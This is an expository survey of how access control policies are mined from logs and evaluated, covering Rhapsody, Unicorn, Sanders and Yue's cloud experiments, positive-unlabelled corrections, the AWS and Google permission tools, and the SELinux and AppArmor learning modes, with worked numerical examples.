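Cotrini Jimenez compared Rhapsody with several other miners on the two Amazon datasets, the ETH Zurich computer lab's log and some synthetic organisations. He gave each miner 80% of each log and tested the resulting policy on the held-out 20%. The *true positive rate* is the share of authorised held-out requests that the policy grants, and the *false positive rate* is the share of refused ones that it grants. For each miner he tried many settings and kept the policy with the best overall score among those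 with a false positive rate below 5%.

Rhapsody's true positive rate was above 80% in most cases, with a false positive rate close to zero. Xu and Stoller's miner had a true positive rate close to zero on the sparse logs and did not finish within 24 hours on the ETH log.

Cotrini Jimenez explains that Xu and Stoller designed their miner mainly for logs that contain a large share of all possible requests. Their rule score suggests how it goes wrong on sparser logs. If a log contains 7% of the possible requests, 90% of the requests a general rule grants may be unlogged. The penalty for unlogged grants then makes the rule's score negative once *w*′ exceeds about 1.1, which leaves the miner with rules that grant little beyond the log. A policy that grants only the 80% of requests used to mine it grants none of the other 20%, so its true positive rate on those is zero.

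APRIORI-SD had the opposite problem. Its overly permissive rules led to false positive rates above 10%. Stricter settings brought the rate under the 5% limit, but then the true positive rate was below 40%. The clearest comparison comes from the synthetic organisations, where Rhapsody's true positive rate was close to 100%. (The thesis also criticises APRIORI-C but does not list it among the miners in this experiment.)

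The synthetic organisations suited Rhapsody well. Each permission was open to every job except one, and the log included one refused request from somebody in the excluded job. Rhapsody discards any rule that covers a refusal, so that entry was enough to block every rule that would grant the permission to the excluded job, provided it fell in the 80% of the log that the miner received.

The low false positive rates on real logs are less informative than they look, because the policies were chosen subject to a 5% limit on that rate and the logs contained few refusals to test them on. The percentages given earlier for the ETH lab imply at most about 500 requests and 25 refusals, so a fifth of the log would contain around five. A policy could do well on those five and still admit thousands of students whom the university wants to keep out.

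Rhapsody also produced shorter policies than two general-purpose learning programs. On the first Amazon dataset, policies from CN2, which builds rules one condition at a time, were at least twice as long as Rhapsody's, and those extracted from a decision tree were ten times as long. Policy length matters if an administrator has to decide about the groups that the miner can't resolve.

### Objections from Sanders and Yue

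Sanders and Yue object that Rhapsody has no way to weigh wrong refusals against wrong permissions. This is mostly fair. *K* does set a rough trade-off between them, since a *K* of 0.3 lets each sizeable group contain up to seven unlogged requests for every three logged ones. But the method doesn't represent the harm of refusing someone, and within one run it uses the same *K* for a meeting room as for a register of controlled drugs.

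Rhapsody uses only the attributes of users and permissions, so its rules can't depend on the circumstances of a request, such as the time or the user's location.

Their third objection is to Rhapsody's speed. A request with *n* attribute values can satisfy up to 2ⁿ rules, because a rule may require or ignore each value. That is 1,024 rules for 10 attributes and about a million for 20. In the worst case, Rhapsody's running time grows with the fourth power of this number, so it could increase about a trillionfold when going from 10 attributes to 20. Sanders and Yue's own data had more than 1,700 attributes.

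Cotrini Jimenez anticipates this objection, noting that access control data usually has fewer than 20 attributes, that the Amazon data has fewer than 15, and that Rhapsody finished every dataset within 24 hours. Organisations rarely need a new policy in a hurry. He also suggests selecting the most relevant attributes before running the miner, but this would also affect which rules pass. Leaving out the city in the Boston and Denver example would remove the group that caused "any engineer" to fail, so the rule would pass again.

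### What Unicorn changes

Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin returned to the problem with Luca Corinzia in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, whose general method for building miners is called Unicorn. The designer of a miner describes the policy language in logic and supplies a formula that scores any policy against the data. For logs, they propose a score in which lower is better:

penalty = *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × authorised requests refused + *w*₃ × refused requests granted + *w*₄ × unlogged requests granted

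This provides the weighting that Sanders and Yue found missing. A recorded refusal now adds *w*₃ to the penalty instead of disqualifying the rule, so one mistaken refusal of a US engineer need not block access for the other seven.

Unicorn searches by breaking a policy into small choices, such as whether the third rule should require the user to be an engineer. It starts by giving each possible answer a random probability. It then goes through the choices repeatedly, raising the probability of answers that lead to a lower average penalty, given the current probabilities for the other choices. Differences in the penalty count for more with each round, so poor policies gradually drop out. At the end it takes the most likely answer to each choice. This usually finds a good policy, but unlike Rhapsody it doesn't guarantee finding every rule that meets a stated standard.

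The weights matter a great deal when authorised requests are rare. Suppose 5 of a department's 100 members have used a permission. If every disagreement with the data counts equally, admitting the department produces 95 errors and refusing it produces 5. In some experiments, Cotrini Jimenez found that miners with equal weights produced policies that authorised nobody. Raising the weight on authorised requests solved this, although he warns that raising it too far makes policies too permissive.

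Unicorn also drops Rhapsody's test of each group, so it loses the protection against rules like "anyone in France". I compare two policies for the 48 users, setting *w*₁ to 1 and measuring size by the number of attribute values in the rules. Neither policy refuses a logged user, and I assume neither covers a recorded refusal.

| Policy | Size | Unlogged users admitted | Penalty if *w*₄ = 0.5 | Penalty if *w*₄ = 1 |
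|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in France, and any engineer | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Any engineer, French managers and French secretaries | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The better policy includes the French technicians at the lower weight and leaves them out at the higher weight. Whether it includes them depends on a penalty that applies equally to all unlogged requests, as it did with the scores Rhapsody was meant to improve on.

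On four logs from the first Amazon dataset, this made little difference to the measured results. Unicorn's true positive rates were within 5% of Rhapsody's, and its false positive rates were below 5%. Its policies were simpler and had similar or higher *precision*, which is the share of a policy's grants outside the training data that the log recorded as authorised. Precision is an average over the whole policy, so it can stay high even if one small group gets access for no good reason.

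Unicorn's policies granted at least 40% of the authorised test requests on every Amazon log, but at least 80% on only some of them. If Rhapsody's rates, described as "above 80% in most cases", were within 5% of Unicorn's, they were probably also well below 80% on at least one log.

*The Next 700 Policy Miners* is also more cautious than the earlier work about groups that barely appear in the log. Rhapsody refuses them by default. The later paper has the administrator review the mined policy and decide how to treat them, which is one reason it aims for a simple policy. For the 48 users, someone in the organisation would have to decide about the French technicians and the US secretaries, and would say no to the technicians and yes to the secretaries.

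## How can a mined policy be tested when forbidden requests are unlabelled?

An administrator who knows that the French technicians should be denied access and the US secretaries allowed it can tell a good policy from a bad one. Researchers who test policy miners rarely have such an administrator to ask, so they usually test the policy against the log itself. In *cross-validation*, they split the log in two, mine a policy from one part (the training log) and check it on the other (the test log).

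### A perfect score for a bad policy

Cotrini Jimenez splits the log of the 48-user organisation in this way and gives the training part to a decision-tree learning program, which produces a policy with two rules, "anyone in France" and "any engineer". This policy decides every request in the test part correctly, even though it grants the permission to the four French technicians. No technician has ever requested the permission, so no split can put a technician's request in the test part.

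Even logs that record refusals, such as the ETH lab's, contain few to test with. A log of successful actions contains no refusals, so the false positive rate is zero divided by zero, and a policy that lets everyone do everything gets the best possible result.

Some definitions of a correct policy have the same weakness. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) requires the mined policy to match the logged decision on each logged request. Kumar and colleagues generated logs from a policy they had written, keeping every permitted request but only 1% of the refused ones. When their miner's policies covered 100% of the logged permissions, they concluded that it had perfectly reconstructed the original policy. Coverage can't show that, but they could have counted the over-assignments directly by comparing the mined policies with the original.

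### Adding the unlogged requests

Cotrini Jimenez proposes *universal cross-validation*, which also tests the policy on requests outside the log. Let *P* be the requests that the policy grants, *H* the authorised requests in the test log, and *R* all the requests in the training log. Then

- true positive rate = |*P* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|
- precision = |*P* ∩ *H*| / |*P* \ *R*|
- F1 = 2 × true positive rate × precision / (true positive rate + precision)

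Precision is calculated over all the requests the policy grants outside the training log, so each unlogged request it grants counts as an error. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The test also measures the false positive rate on the held-out refusals. An administrator can give extra weight to requests for critical permissions.

Suppose we hold out four of the 16 logged users, one from each group that appears in the log: a French engineer, a French manager, a French secretary and a US engineer. The table leaves out recorded refusals.

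| Policy | Users granted | Held-out users granted | All users granted outside the training log | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48 | 4 | 36 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Anyone in France, and any engineer | 24 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Any engineer, French managers and French secretaries | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The intended policy | 28 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Exactly the 16 logged users | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

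Ordinary cross-validation gives all five policies a true positive rate of 100%. Universal cross-validation distinguishes between them, and it correctly ranks the third policy above the second, which admits the technicians. But it gives the perfect score to a copy of the log, and it ranks the intended policy below the second and third because the intended policy admits eight US secretaries who are not in the log.

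As explained earlier, Cotrini Jimenez wants the secretaries to count against a policy, so an administrator shouldn't treat F1 as a measure of how correct a policy is.

The score also depends on how complete the log is. Suppose a policy grants exactly what it should, the log contains a share *c* of those entitlements, and the test holds out 20% of the log. The policy's precision is then 0.2*c* / (1 − 0.8*c*), which is 100% for a complete log, 64% at 90% completeness and 17% at 50%. A low F1 score may therefore reflect an incomplete log rather than a bad policy, and scores from different logs are not comparable.

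Cotrini Jimenez used both kinds of cross-validation to choose settings for several miners, running each five times. In 80% of cases, the policy chosen by universal cross-validation scored at least as high on F1 as the policy chosen by ordinary cross-validation, and in most cases the improvement was at least 30%. Most of these policies also had a false positive rate of zero.

Universal cross-validation selects the policy with the highest F1, so it should usually do well on F1, and the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment does show that ordinary cross-validation often picks policies with many unlogged grants, but it can't show how many of those grants were wrong.

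### Testing on the following month

Sanders and Yue treat access control as a prediction problem. They mine a policy from one stretch of the log, the *observation period*, and test it on the stretch immediately after, the *operation period*. A random split would mix the two periods. If an accountant moved to sales in June, for example, some of her sales work would end up in the training log, even though a policy mined in May could not have used it.

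Their test sorts the results into four groups:

- a true positive is an action that the policy grants and somebody takes during the operation period;
- a false positive is one that the policy grants and nobody takes;
- a false negative is one that the policy refuses and somebody attempts;
- a true negative is one that the policy refuses and nobody attempts.

The true positive rate counts events, so an action that people take 1,000 times counts 1,000 times. The false positive rate counts each possible combination of attribute values once.

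Sanders and Yue used data from a software company that ran 77 of Amazon's cloud computing services under an "allow all" style of policy. The data cover 16 months from March 2017 and contain 4.7 million events by 38 people. They exclude events generated by automated programs, which were so regular that simple methods could handle them. The people were much less regular, using 168 different actions each on average, with a standard deviation of 179.

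The events had 1,748 attributes, too many to list every combination. Sanders and Yue kept the 15 most common useful ones for most of their experiments and simplified some of the values. For example, they replaced internet addresses with the US state or country they came from, because the company's administrators said users' addresses changed often. This left 510 million valid combinations.

To compare methods, they mined policies using different weights in the C-score, their formula for balancing coverage of the log against unused grants. They then plotted the policies' true positive rates against their false positive rates. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

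| Length of observation period | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

A longer period generally let the miner grant more of the actions people later took, and it made the curve smoother. But it also gave the miner more old activity to turn into permissions, which tends to raise the false positive rate. The area under the curve peaked at 30 days, though the differences are all small.

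Sanders and Yue then compared their attribute-based rules with roles, using 40 attributes and between 1.5 billion and 8.6 billion combinations. The area was 0.9973 for the attribute-based rules and 0.9269 for roles. With 30 days of data, the attribute miner could grant more of the actions people needed than the role miner did with 120 days. It could also leave fewer unused permissions than the role miner did with three days.

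The role miner grants the permissions it has seen in use. Sanders and Yue call it naive, although they had found that it did well against more sophisticated role miners when wrong grants and wrong refusals mattered equally. The role miner had no weight to adjust, so they varied the length of its observation period. The comparison is good evidence that their miner beats this one, but weaker evidence about roles in general.

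### Five per cent of 510 million

With the C-score's weight set to 1/10, the false positive rate was 5%. Out of 510 million combinations, that is about 25 million that the policy granted and nobody used.

People used only a small fraction of the combinations that the policy grants. Even if each of the 4.7 million events in the 16 months had used a different combination, they would have covered fewer than one in six of the grants. An average month has about 294,000 events, which could cover at most about 1%.

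The false positive rate can also fall without any improvement in the policy. Suppose Amazon added enough new services to double the number of possible combinations, and the policy refused all the new ones. The same 25 million unused grants would then make up 2.5% of the total instead of 5%.

The area under the curve has a related problem because it averages over every false positive rate, including those no administrator would consider. At a rate of 50%, a policy would grant about 255 million unused combinations, yet that rate counts as much as any other. Sanders and Yue compared six scoring formulas by this area, and even the worst scored 0.9922.

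Precision would reveal the problem, but they decided against it. They argue that it is unsuitable when the space is many times larger than the log, because it mixes true positives, which depend on the length of the log, with false positives, which depend on the size of the space. Precision would indeed be very low for almost any policy here because almost all of the grants go unused, and a security team would presumably want to know that.

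Still, the figure of 25 million unused combinations overstates the number of separate dangers, because one permission can account for many combinations. Suppose Alice can start a virtual machine from any of 20 places using any of ten kinds of software. That permission counts as 200 combinations, and she might use only two of them. This also affects the comparison with roles, because a role cannot specify a place or a kind of software, so each permission in it includes many unused combinations. Attribute-based rules can avoid these by naming the usual place and software. This is a real advantage if it stops a thief who logs in from abroad with Alice's password, but it matters much less if the person abroad is Alice on holiday.

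A true positive rate of 99.9% in a month with 294,000 events means the policy would have refused about 290 attempts. Because the rate counts events, those refusals could include every attempt at some rare but urgent task.

### A test of permission or a forecast of use?

Because the company's policy is "allow all", the log records what people tried to do without any gaps caused by refusals. This makes it close to an ideal record of needed permissions, at least for those that came up within 16 months.

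The log contains no information about limits because none were enforced. The enforced policy allowed all 25 million unused grants, so none was an over-assignment by that standard. Some surely were over-assignments under the intended policy, but nothing in the data shows which. The test measures whether a grant was used in the next period.

The accesses in the log and the accesses the company wants to allow can differ in either direction. If the company wants its accountant to be able to download the annual tax records, that permission counts as a false positive in every month she doesn't use it. If an engineer reads a colleague's private files during the operation period, his access counts as a true positive for any policy that allows it and a false negative for any policy that would have stopped him.

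These figures are adequate for a security team that wants to remove unused permissions, because it needs a forecast of use. They don't show that a miner has discovered what the company permits.

### Comparing with a known policy

If the true policy is available, the tester can find the mined policy's errors without guessing, by listing every request on which the two policies disagree. Researchers therefore often generate logs from policies they have written, even though such policies can suit the miner, as they did in the synthetic tests described earlier. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, note that real policies and logs are rarely public.

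A tester with a written policy but no complete set of rules might try to use the text to list forbidden requests. If a handbook says that only lecturers may change scores, everyone else's attempts to change them could serve as labelled refusals. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked how well this works on every possible request under five public policies, using prohibitions that a reader had taken from explicit restrictions of the form "only X may do Y".

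Of 23 such prohibitions written by one of the researchers, 16 covered at least one request that the policy grants. Three language models that had seen only the text did a little better: 63 of their 109 prohibitions were wrong. The main cause was that a restriction in one section of a policy doesn't cancel a permission in another. In 97% of the cases where a prohibition was wrong, a different rule granted the request. A test built from these prohibitions would therefore mark some correct grants as errors.

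Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also show why a test has to report wrong grants and wrong refusals separately. A policy can avoid either kind of error entirely by refusing or granting every request. They compared mined rules with a machine-learned model on the E-Document policy, using five ways of choosing the rules. For four of the five, the rules looked better than the model on one measure and worse on the other.

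### Correcting for permitted requests that nobody made

Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning have looked for ways to correct a test that counts every unlabelled case as negative. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive a simple formula. In terms of an access log, let

- *u* be the share of unlogged requests that the policy grants;
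- *a* be the share of unlogged requests that are in fact permitted;
- *t* be the policy's true positive rate.

The policy's unlogged grants consist of permitted requests, which make up *a* × *t* of all unlogged requests, and forbidden ones, which make up (1 − *a*) × the true false positive rate. Rearranging gives

false positive rate = (*u* − *a* × *t*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a policy grants 5% of 510 million unused combinations and has a true positive rate of 99%. It wrongly grants about 20 million if the company would want to permit 1% of those combinations, but only about 5 million if the company would want to permit 4%. The log is the same in both cases, so the share the company would want to permit has to come from another source. If the policy is judged against the company's enforced policy, *a* is 100% and the formula divides by zero, because there are no forbidden requests from which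 to calculate a false positive rate.

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 data sets with known answers by hiding most of the labels. Without correction, the area under the curve was consistently too low. When they supplied the true share of hidden positives, the corrected figures were very close to the true values. Using a program to estimate the share also worked well overall, but not always. On a banking data set, the uncorrected area was off by 0.042 on average, while the figure corrected with an estimated share was off by at least 0.088. They note that estimating the share is an ill-posed problem without a further assumption about the negatives.

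The share of unlabelled cases assumed to be positive can even change which policy looks best. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) compare two models. The second has the larger area under the curve, 73.2% against 72.5%, if every unlabelled case counts as negative, but the first leads by 75.5% to 74.7% if 10% of those cases are positive. They suggest taking the share from outside knowledge where possible. In medical data, for instance, many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, but there are published figures on how common the disease is, whereas no such figures exist for a company's access rules.

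Both methods also assume that the known positives are a random sample of all the positives. This assumption fails in the 48-user organisation, where the true share is known. There, 32 users do not appear in the log, and both policies grant all four of the held-out users, so *t* is 100%.

| Policy | Reference | Unlogged users permitted (*a*) | Uncorrected false positive rate (*u*) | Corrected rate | True rate |
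|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in France, and any engineer | Enforced policy | 12.5% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Any engineer, French managers and French secretaries | Enforced policy | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 14% |
| Anyone in France, and any engineer | Intended policy | 37.5% | 25% | −20% | 20% |
| Any engineer, French managers and French secretaries | Intended policy | 37.5% | 12.5% | −40% | 0% |

The correction is right in one of the four cases. It assumes that a policy which grants all the held-out users also grants all the permitted users who aren't in the log. This holds in the first row, where the missing users are the French technicians and the policy grants them access. In the other rows the policy leaves out some or all of the missing users. Where the estimated rate is negative, the error is easy to see, and Jain and colleagues mention that their estimates can fall outside the possible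 range. The error in the second row is hidden because the policy grants four unlogged users and the enforced policy also permits four, although they are different people.

A tester can avoid these assumptions by getting some labels. Suppose an administrator reviews 100 of a policy's unlogged grants, chosen at random, and rejects 30. Then roughly 30% of all its unlogged grants are wrong, give or take nine percentage points. This estimate holds however large the request space is and however requests came to be logged. The administrator review that *The Next 700 Policy Miners* already calls for could provide these labels.

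A random sample of the whole policy may miss a small group, so sampling some grants from each rule is better. The rule "anyone in France" has only four unlogged grants, all to technicians, and asking about any one of them would be enough to reject the rule.

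## How do working systems handle permissions that are needed but rarely used?

An administrator can review a sample of the permissions that a mined policy grants but that never appear in the log. This can reveal permissions that nobody should have, but it won't reveal a permission that the miner left out and that somebody will need next January. Companies risk removing such a permission whenever they use logs to remove unused ones, and how often they do so depends largely on the length of the log.

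### What a 90-day log catches

Suppose someone uses a permission *λ* times a year on average, at random times, and the log covers *t* years. The chance that the log contains at least one use is

1 − e^(−*λt*).

| Average use | 7-day log | 30-day log | 90-day log | One-year log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 10% |
| Once a year | 2% | 8% | 22% | 63% |
| Four times a year | 7% | 28% | 63% | 98% |
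| Monthly | 21% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |

If an organisation has 50 permissions that people need about once a year, a 90-day log will miss about 39 of them. Catching 95% of them would take three years of logs.

Ninety days without use is also weak evidence that a permission is unnecessary. Suppose an administrator thinks an employee is equally likely to need a permission once a year on average or never. After 90 days without use, the probability that she needs it is 44%. After a full year, it is 27%.

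Many rare tasks happen at predictable times. If an accountant closes the books in early January, that work will appear in a 90-day log that ends on 31 March, but not in one that ends on 30 September. Doubling the September log to 180 days doesn't help, because it then starts in April. She may use the permission 12 times while closing the books, an average of once a month, but the log will contain all 12 uses or none. For work with a known date, the administrator should choose a log period that includes that date.

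Regular timing makes more frequent tasks likelier to appear in a log. A 90-day log has about a 99% chance of including a task done every three months on average if the dates are evenly spaced, compared with 63% if they are random.

Backups are a harder case because making a copy and restoring it can require different permissions. A program that copies a database every night leaves 90 entries in a 90-day log. If a company has to restore the database once in ten years, the log has a 2.4% chance of containing a restoration. If it doesn't, an administrator who removes unused permissions would remove the one needed to restore the database. The company would discover this during an emergency, when the people who could correct the policy may be hard to reach or locked out themselves.

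The company can get around this by practising a database restore while it is collecting the log. The log will then include the necessary permissions, at least for the kind of failure the company rehearsed.

Sanders and Yue found that 30 days of logs worked best, but their true positive rate counts events, and an annual task contributes hardly any. Their finding therefore doesn't justify using a short log for rare tasks.

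### Tightening the policy that exists

An administrator can also use a log to narrow an existing policy instead of writing a new one. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The program looks for the small change that makes the policy least permissive while still allowing every logged request.

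In one example, an instructor called Emma has teaching assistants who download students' work, grade it and upload the graded versions. She doesn't yet know the folder names or the assistants' internet addresses, so she starts with a broad policy. Before term, the assistants do a practice run, and a program narrows the policy to fit the log of that run.

| Activity | Original policy | Logged requests | Narrowed policy |
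|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Any action starting with "Get", on any class file | Fetching three files from the "fall" folder | Fetching any file from the "fall" folder |
| Uploading | Any action starting with "Put", on any class file | Uploading two files to the graded-work folder for fall | Uploading any file to that folder |
| Encryption | Any action with any key, from any address | Encrypting and decrypting with one key, from three addresses | Encrypting and decrypting with that key, from a block of 65,536 addresses |

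The program first turns each logged request into the narrowest pattern that allows it, then merges the patterns. For instance, it merges two file paths into their shared beginning followed by a wildcard, which stands for any text. The longest beginning that the three internet addresses share, even in binary, is 10.226, so the program allows every address that starts with 10.226.

D'Antoni and colleagues choose the permitted patterns so that there is normally a single tightest answer. If a pattern could have its wildcard at either end, the strings "aa" and "aaa" would have two equally good generalisations, "starts with aa" and "ends with aa", and the log would give no basis for choosing between them. When only one kind is allowed, the program can merge the requests in any order and get the same result. The tightest answer is again the closure from learning theory, with small edits of the existing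 policy as the candidates.

The narrowed policy does part of what Emma wanted. Her assistants can no longer overwrite students' submissions, because they can upload only to the graded-work folder. She also wanted to stop them from looking at submissions from groups they weren't responsible for, but the new policy still lets them download everything in the "fall" folder. If the next term's files go into a folder called "spring", the system will refuse every request for them. The practice run covered only one term, so the program couldn't learn that the folder name would change.

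The program also guarantees that the new policy never grants anything the old one refused. This reassures security teams but prevents the program from correcting a wrongful refusal. In the 48-user organisation, it would leave the US secretaries without access.

The program might not remove the French technicians' access either. To keep policies readable, it changes only the values of attributes already in a rule. It could change "country: France, job: any" to "country: France, job: engineer, manager or secretary". But a rule with only "country: France" has no job attribute, so the program would leave it unchanged and the technicians would keep their access.

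### Three months of real logs

D'Antoni and colleagues tested the program on 11 AWS *roles*, identities that people or programs take on to do particular tasks. Coworkers at their company volunteered the roles. The logs covered three consecutive months of 2023 and contained roughly 65,000 to 320,000 requests per role.

On average, the program removed 76% of the actions that a role's policy allowed. The largest reduction was from 235 actions to 2. The paper reports the smallest reduction as 50%, but its figures for one role, which went from 7 actions to 4, give 43%. The program also narrowed or removed 88% of the entries that specify which resources a role may use.

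To see whether the new policies were too tight, D'Antoni and colleagues narrowed each policy using only the first part of its log, then checked how many requests in the full log it allowed. Six of the 11 policies allowed every request when narrowed using the first 5% of the log, and all 11 did when narrowed using the first half. The worst result they mention is for a role whose policy, based on the first 10% of its log, allowed only 62% of the requests. In the roles that needed more data, the early requests created resources or wrote data that later requests deleted or moved elsewhere.

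They conclude that policies based on more than two months of logs generalise well to unseen requests. That is fair for these roles' routine work, but the test was unlikely to detect a problem with annual tasks. Suppose a role needs a permission once a year on average, at random times, and each half of its log covers 45 days. There is a 78% chance that the task doesn't occur in the log at all, and a 12% chance that it occurs in the first half, so the policy allows it. There is only a 10% chance that it first occurs in the second half and counts as an error.

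A second version of the program starts from the unused permissions, which AWS can list, and adds a rule that denies them. At first, it generalised from the names of unused actions as it did from file paths. Actions from different services have names with no shared beginning, so the pattern became a single wildcard, and the new rule denied every request for all the roles tested. After D'Antoni and colleagues switched to listing the actions separately, the program removed an average of 57% of the allowed actions for six roles, using 180 days of data.

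A deny rule makes a rarely used permission harder to restore. In AWS, it overrides any rule that grants the same request. When the accountant complains in January, an administrator has to add the missing permission and also find and edit the deny rule before she can get access.

### What Amazon offers its customers

AWS also has a tool that drafts a new policy from a log. According to *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* (the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud), the administrator picks a user or role and a period of up to 90 days. The tool lists the services and actions used in that period, and the administrator edits the list before applying it.

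AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists 90 days as both the default and the maximum, along with limits of 100,000 log files and 25 GB of data for each policy. Administrators may well use a shorter period, since AWS recommends the shortest possible one to save processing time. The walk-through in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* selects the last seven days, which gives only a 21% chance of catching a task that someone does at random times, about once a month.

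The draft omits some permissions no matter how often people use them. The tool doesn't identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage service. It also leaves out PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, because the log doesn't track its use. For some other services, the tool detects that a role used the service but not which actions it took, so the administrator has to add those by hand.

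The tool may also draft permissions for actions that should not be allowed. AWS notes that the tool reviews all events in the log, including denied actions, but doesn't explain whether a denied action can become a permission in the draft. If it can, an administrator who approves the draft without checking it could grant access that the old policy had denied.

The documentation doesn't describe any forecasting of future needs, so the administrator has to remember the January accounts and the backups, and add those permissions during the review.

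### What Google predicts

Google Cloud compares the permissions in each user's or program's role with those used in the last 90 days, and suggests removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one. According to *Overview of role recommendations*, the service also uses machine learning to identify permissions in the role that the user or program is likely to need despite not using them recently.

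Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, explain that the forecast is needed because any 90-day period misses some use, for instance when a user is on holiday or a scheduled program runs only rarely. The model therefore learns from other users. If many people who use permissions A and B also use C, it predicts that a new user of A and B may need C. It also takes into account which permissions Google's staff have grouped into ready-made roles and how similar the permissions' names are.

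Learning from other users helps when a task is rare for each person but common overall. If 10,000 customers each do the same task once a year at random times, about 2,200 of them will do it in any 90-day period, which is plenty of examples. Learning from others helps much less with a procedure that only one company has. Before training its shared model, Google removes usage patterns that are too rare across its cloud, to protect customers' privacy. It can adapt the model to an individual organisation, but a job that one program does once a year provides very little data to learn from.

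Wang and Yadav don't report how often the predictions are right, so it is hard to judge how many of the missing permissions the model recovers.

Google's tool also allows some unused permissions because it often recommends ready-made roles, which usually contain permissions the user has never exercised. Google Cloud warns that there may be many of these. An administrator who wants the fewest unused permissions can choose a custom role instead, if the tool offers one, but the user then loses any permissions for a forgotten annual task that the ready-made role happened to include.

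By default, Google waits until it has 90 days of data before making a recommendation. Google Cloud's *Configure role recommendation generation* explains how to reduce this to 60 or 30 days for a project. Reducing it to 30 days raises the chance of missing a task done at random times, on average once a month, from 5% to 37%.

Like D'Antoni and colleagues' program, the tool doesn't suggest giving anyone more access than they have, except in some cases involving Google's own service accounts. A person has to accept each recommendation before it takes effect. That person can keep a needed permission that the model recommends removing, but only if they know about the task that requires it.

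### Learning modes in operating systems

The cloud tools start with a broad policy and remove permissions, while operating systems often start with a strict policy and add permissions until programs work. SELinux and AppArmor, for instance, limit what programs on a Linux computer can do. They can let a web server read web pages but not users' private files, even if an attacker takes over the server.

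Writing such a policy by trial and error is slow, because a program often stops at its first refusal and the administrator never sees what it would have tried next. Both systems therefore have a learning mode, called permissive mode in SELinux and complain mode in AppArmor, which allows actions that the policy doesn't grant but records them as violations. AppArmor still blocks anything that a rule explicitly denies. SELinux's audit2allow program turns recorded violations into rules that would permit them. AppArmor has a similar program that prompts the administrator to decide what to do about each log entry.

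A learning mode sets permission to 1 for nearly everything in the earlier formula, rate of entries = rate of attempts × permission. The log then records what programs tried to do, including actions the strict policy would have blocked, but not which attempts were legitimate.

An administrator who accepts every record will get a policy that permits everything the program did, including its mistakes. If an attacker controls the web server during the learning period and reads the password file, the new policy will let the server read that file from then on.

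Innocent mistakes can also produce bad rules. SELinux decides access by the labels attached to files. Suppose someone writes a web page in their home directory and moves it to the web server's directory. The file keeps its old label, which marks it as a user's private file, so SELinux records a violation when the server reads it. The right solution is to correct the label. But audit2allow would turn the record into a rule that lets the web server read any file with that label, including private files in every user's home directory. The violation would then stop appearing in the log, so the problem would look solved.

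Administrators under pressure do make mistakes like this. Xu et al. (2017) found that administrators caused many security misconfigurations by working around refused access through trial and error, which they blame partly on uninformative error messages. A tool that offers a ready-made rule for each refusal removes some of the guesswork, but an administrator can accept the rule without understanding why access was refused.

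Logs from a learning mode can miss rare tasks, just as other logs can. If a program runs in complain mode for a month, the log won't include permissions the program needs only at the end of the year.

Before removing a permission, an administrator can leave it in force for a trial period and have the system record each request the tighter policy would have refused. If the accountant uses the permission in January, she can finish her work, and the administrator learns that the tighter policy was wrong. Unnecessary permissions also stay in place during the trial, so this makes most sense for permissions whose removal would do more harm than their misuse.

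### Refusals and emergency access

Once a tighter policy is in force, refusals become the main source of evidence about which needed permissions it lacks. A refusal alone shows only that somebody attempted the action, so it is more informative when the log also records what happened next. If an administrator grants the permission an hour later, the refusal was probably a mistake. If the user never tries again, they may have clicked on the wrong thing, given up, or borrowed a colleague's password.

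For rare tasks, this evidence arrives when someone needs the permission. That is acceptable when the accountant can wait an hour, but not when a doctor needs the record of an unconscious patient. Some hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal in an emergency, which is called *breaking the glass*. The doctor states a reason, the system opens the record and logs the override, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

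Emergency access changes the earlier calculation for a single permission. In that example, the administrator was justified in granting permanent access at any confidence above about 5%, because there was a 1% chance that the record would be needed and a refusal would then cause £100,000 of harm. If staff can override a refusal, and the short delay and later review cost £20, the administrator would need 99.6% confidence to prefer a permanent grant. The hospital can then refuse access by default and still treat the patient.

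The review also produces a person's judgement about whether an access was proper, which ordinary logs lack. Each reviewed override is a labelled example of a permission that the policy should perhaps contain or that it correctly withheld.

But a system with an override relies on people being afraid of the review. An employee who is about to leave, or a thief with a doctor's password, may not care about it. The labels also get worse when the normal policy is so tight that staff need the override every day, because reviewers will have thousands of cases to check and will probably approve most of them without looking closely.

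### Asking the people who own the doors

An administrator can also ask about a permission before anyone needs it. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011) tested this in a building where people opened office and laboratory doors with their phones. The logs covered 29 users, 25 doors and 10,911 access attempts. Anyone with authority over a door could use a phone to give somebody else access.

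Bauer and colleagues wanted to find people who ought to have access to a door but didn't yet. In their example, a new student named Bob gets access to his office, but his department forgets the shared lab, so he will be locked out the first time he goes there. His office mates all use both rooms, so a program can learn the rule "people who use this office also use the lab" from the log and suggest that Bob's supervisor give him access in advance.

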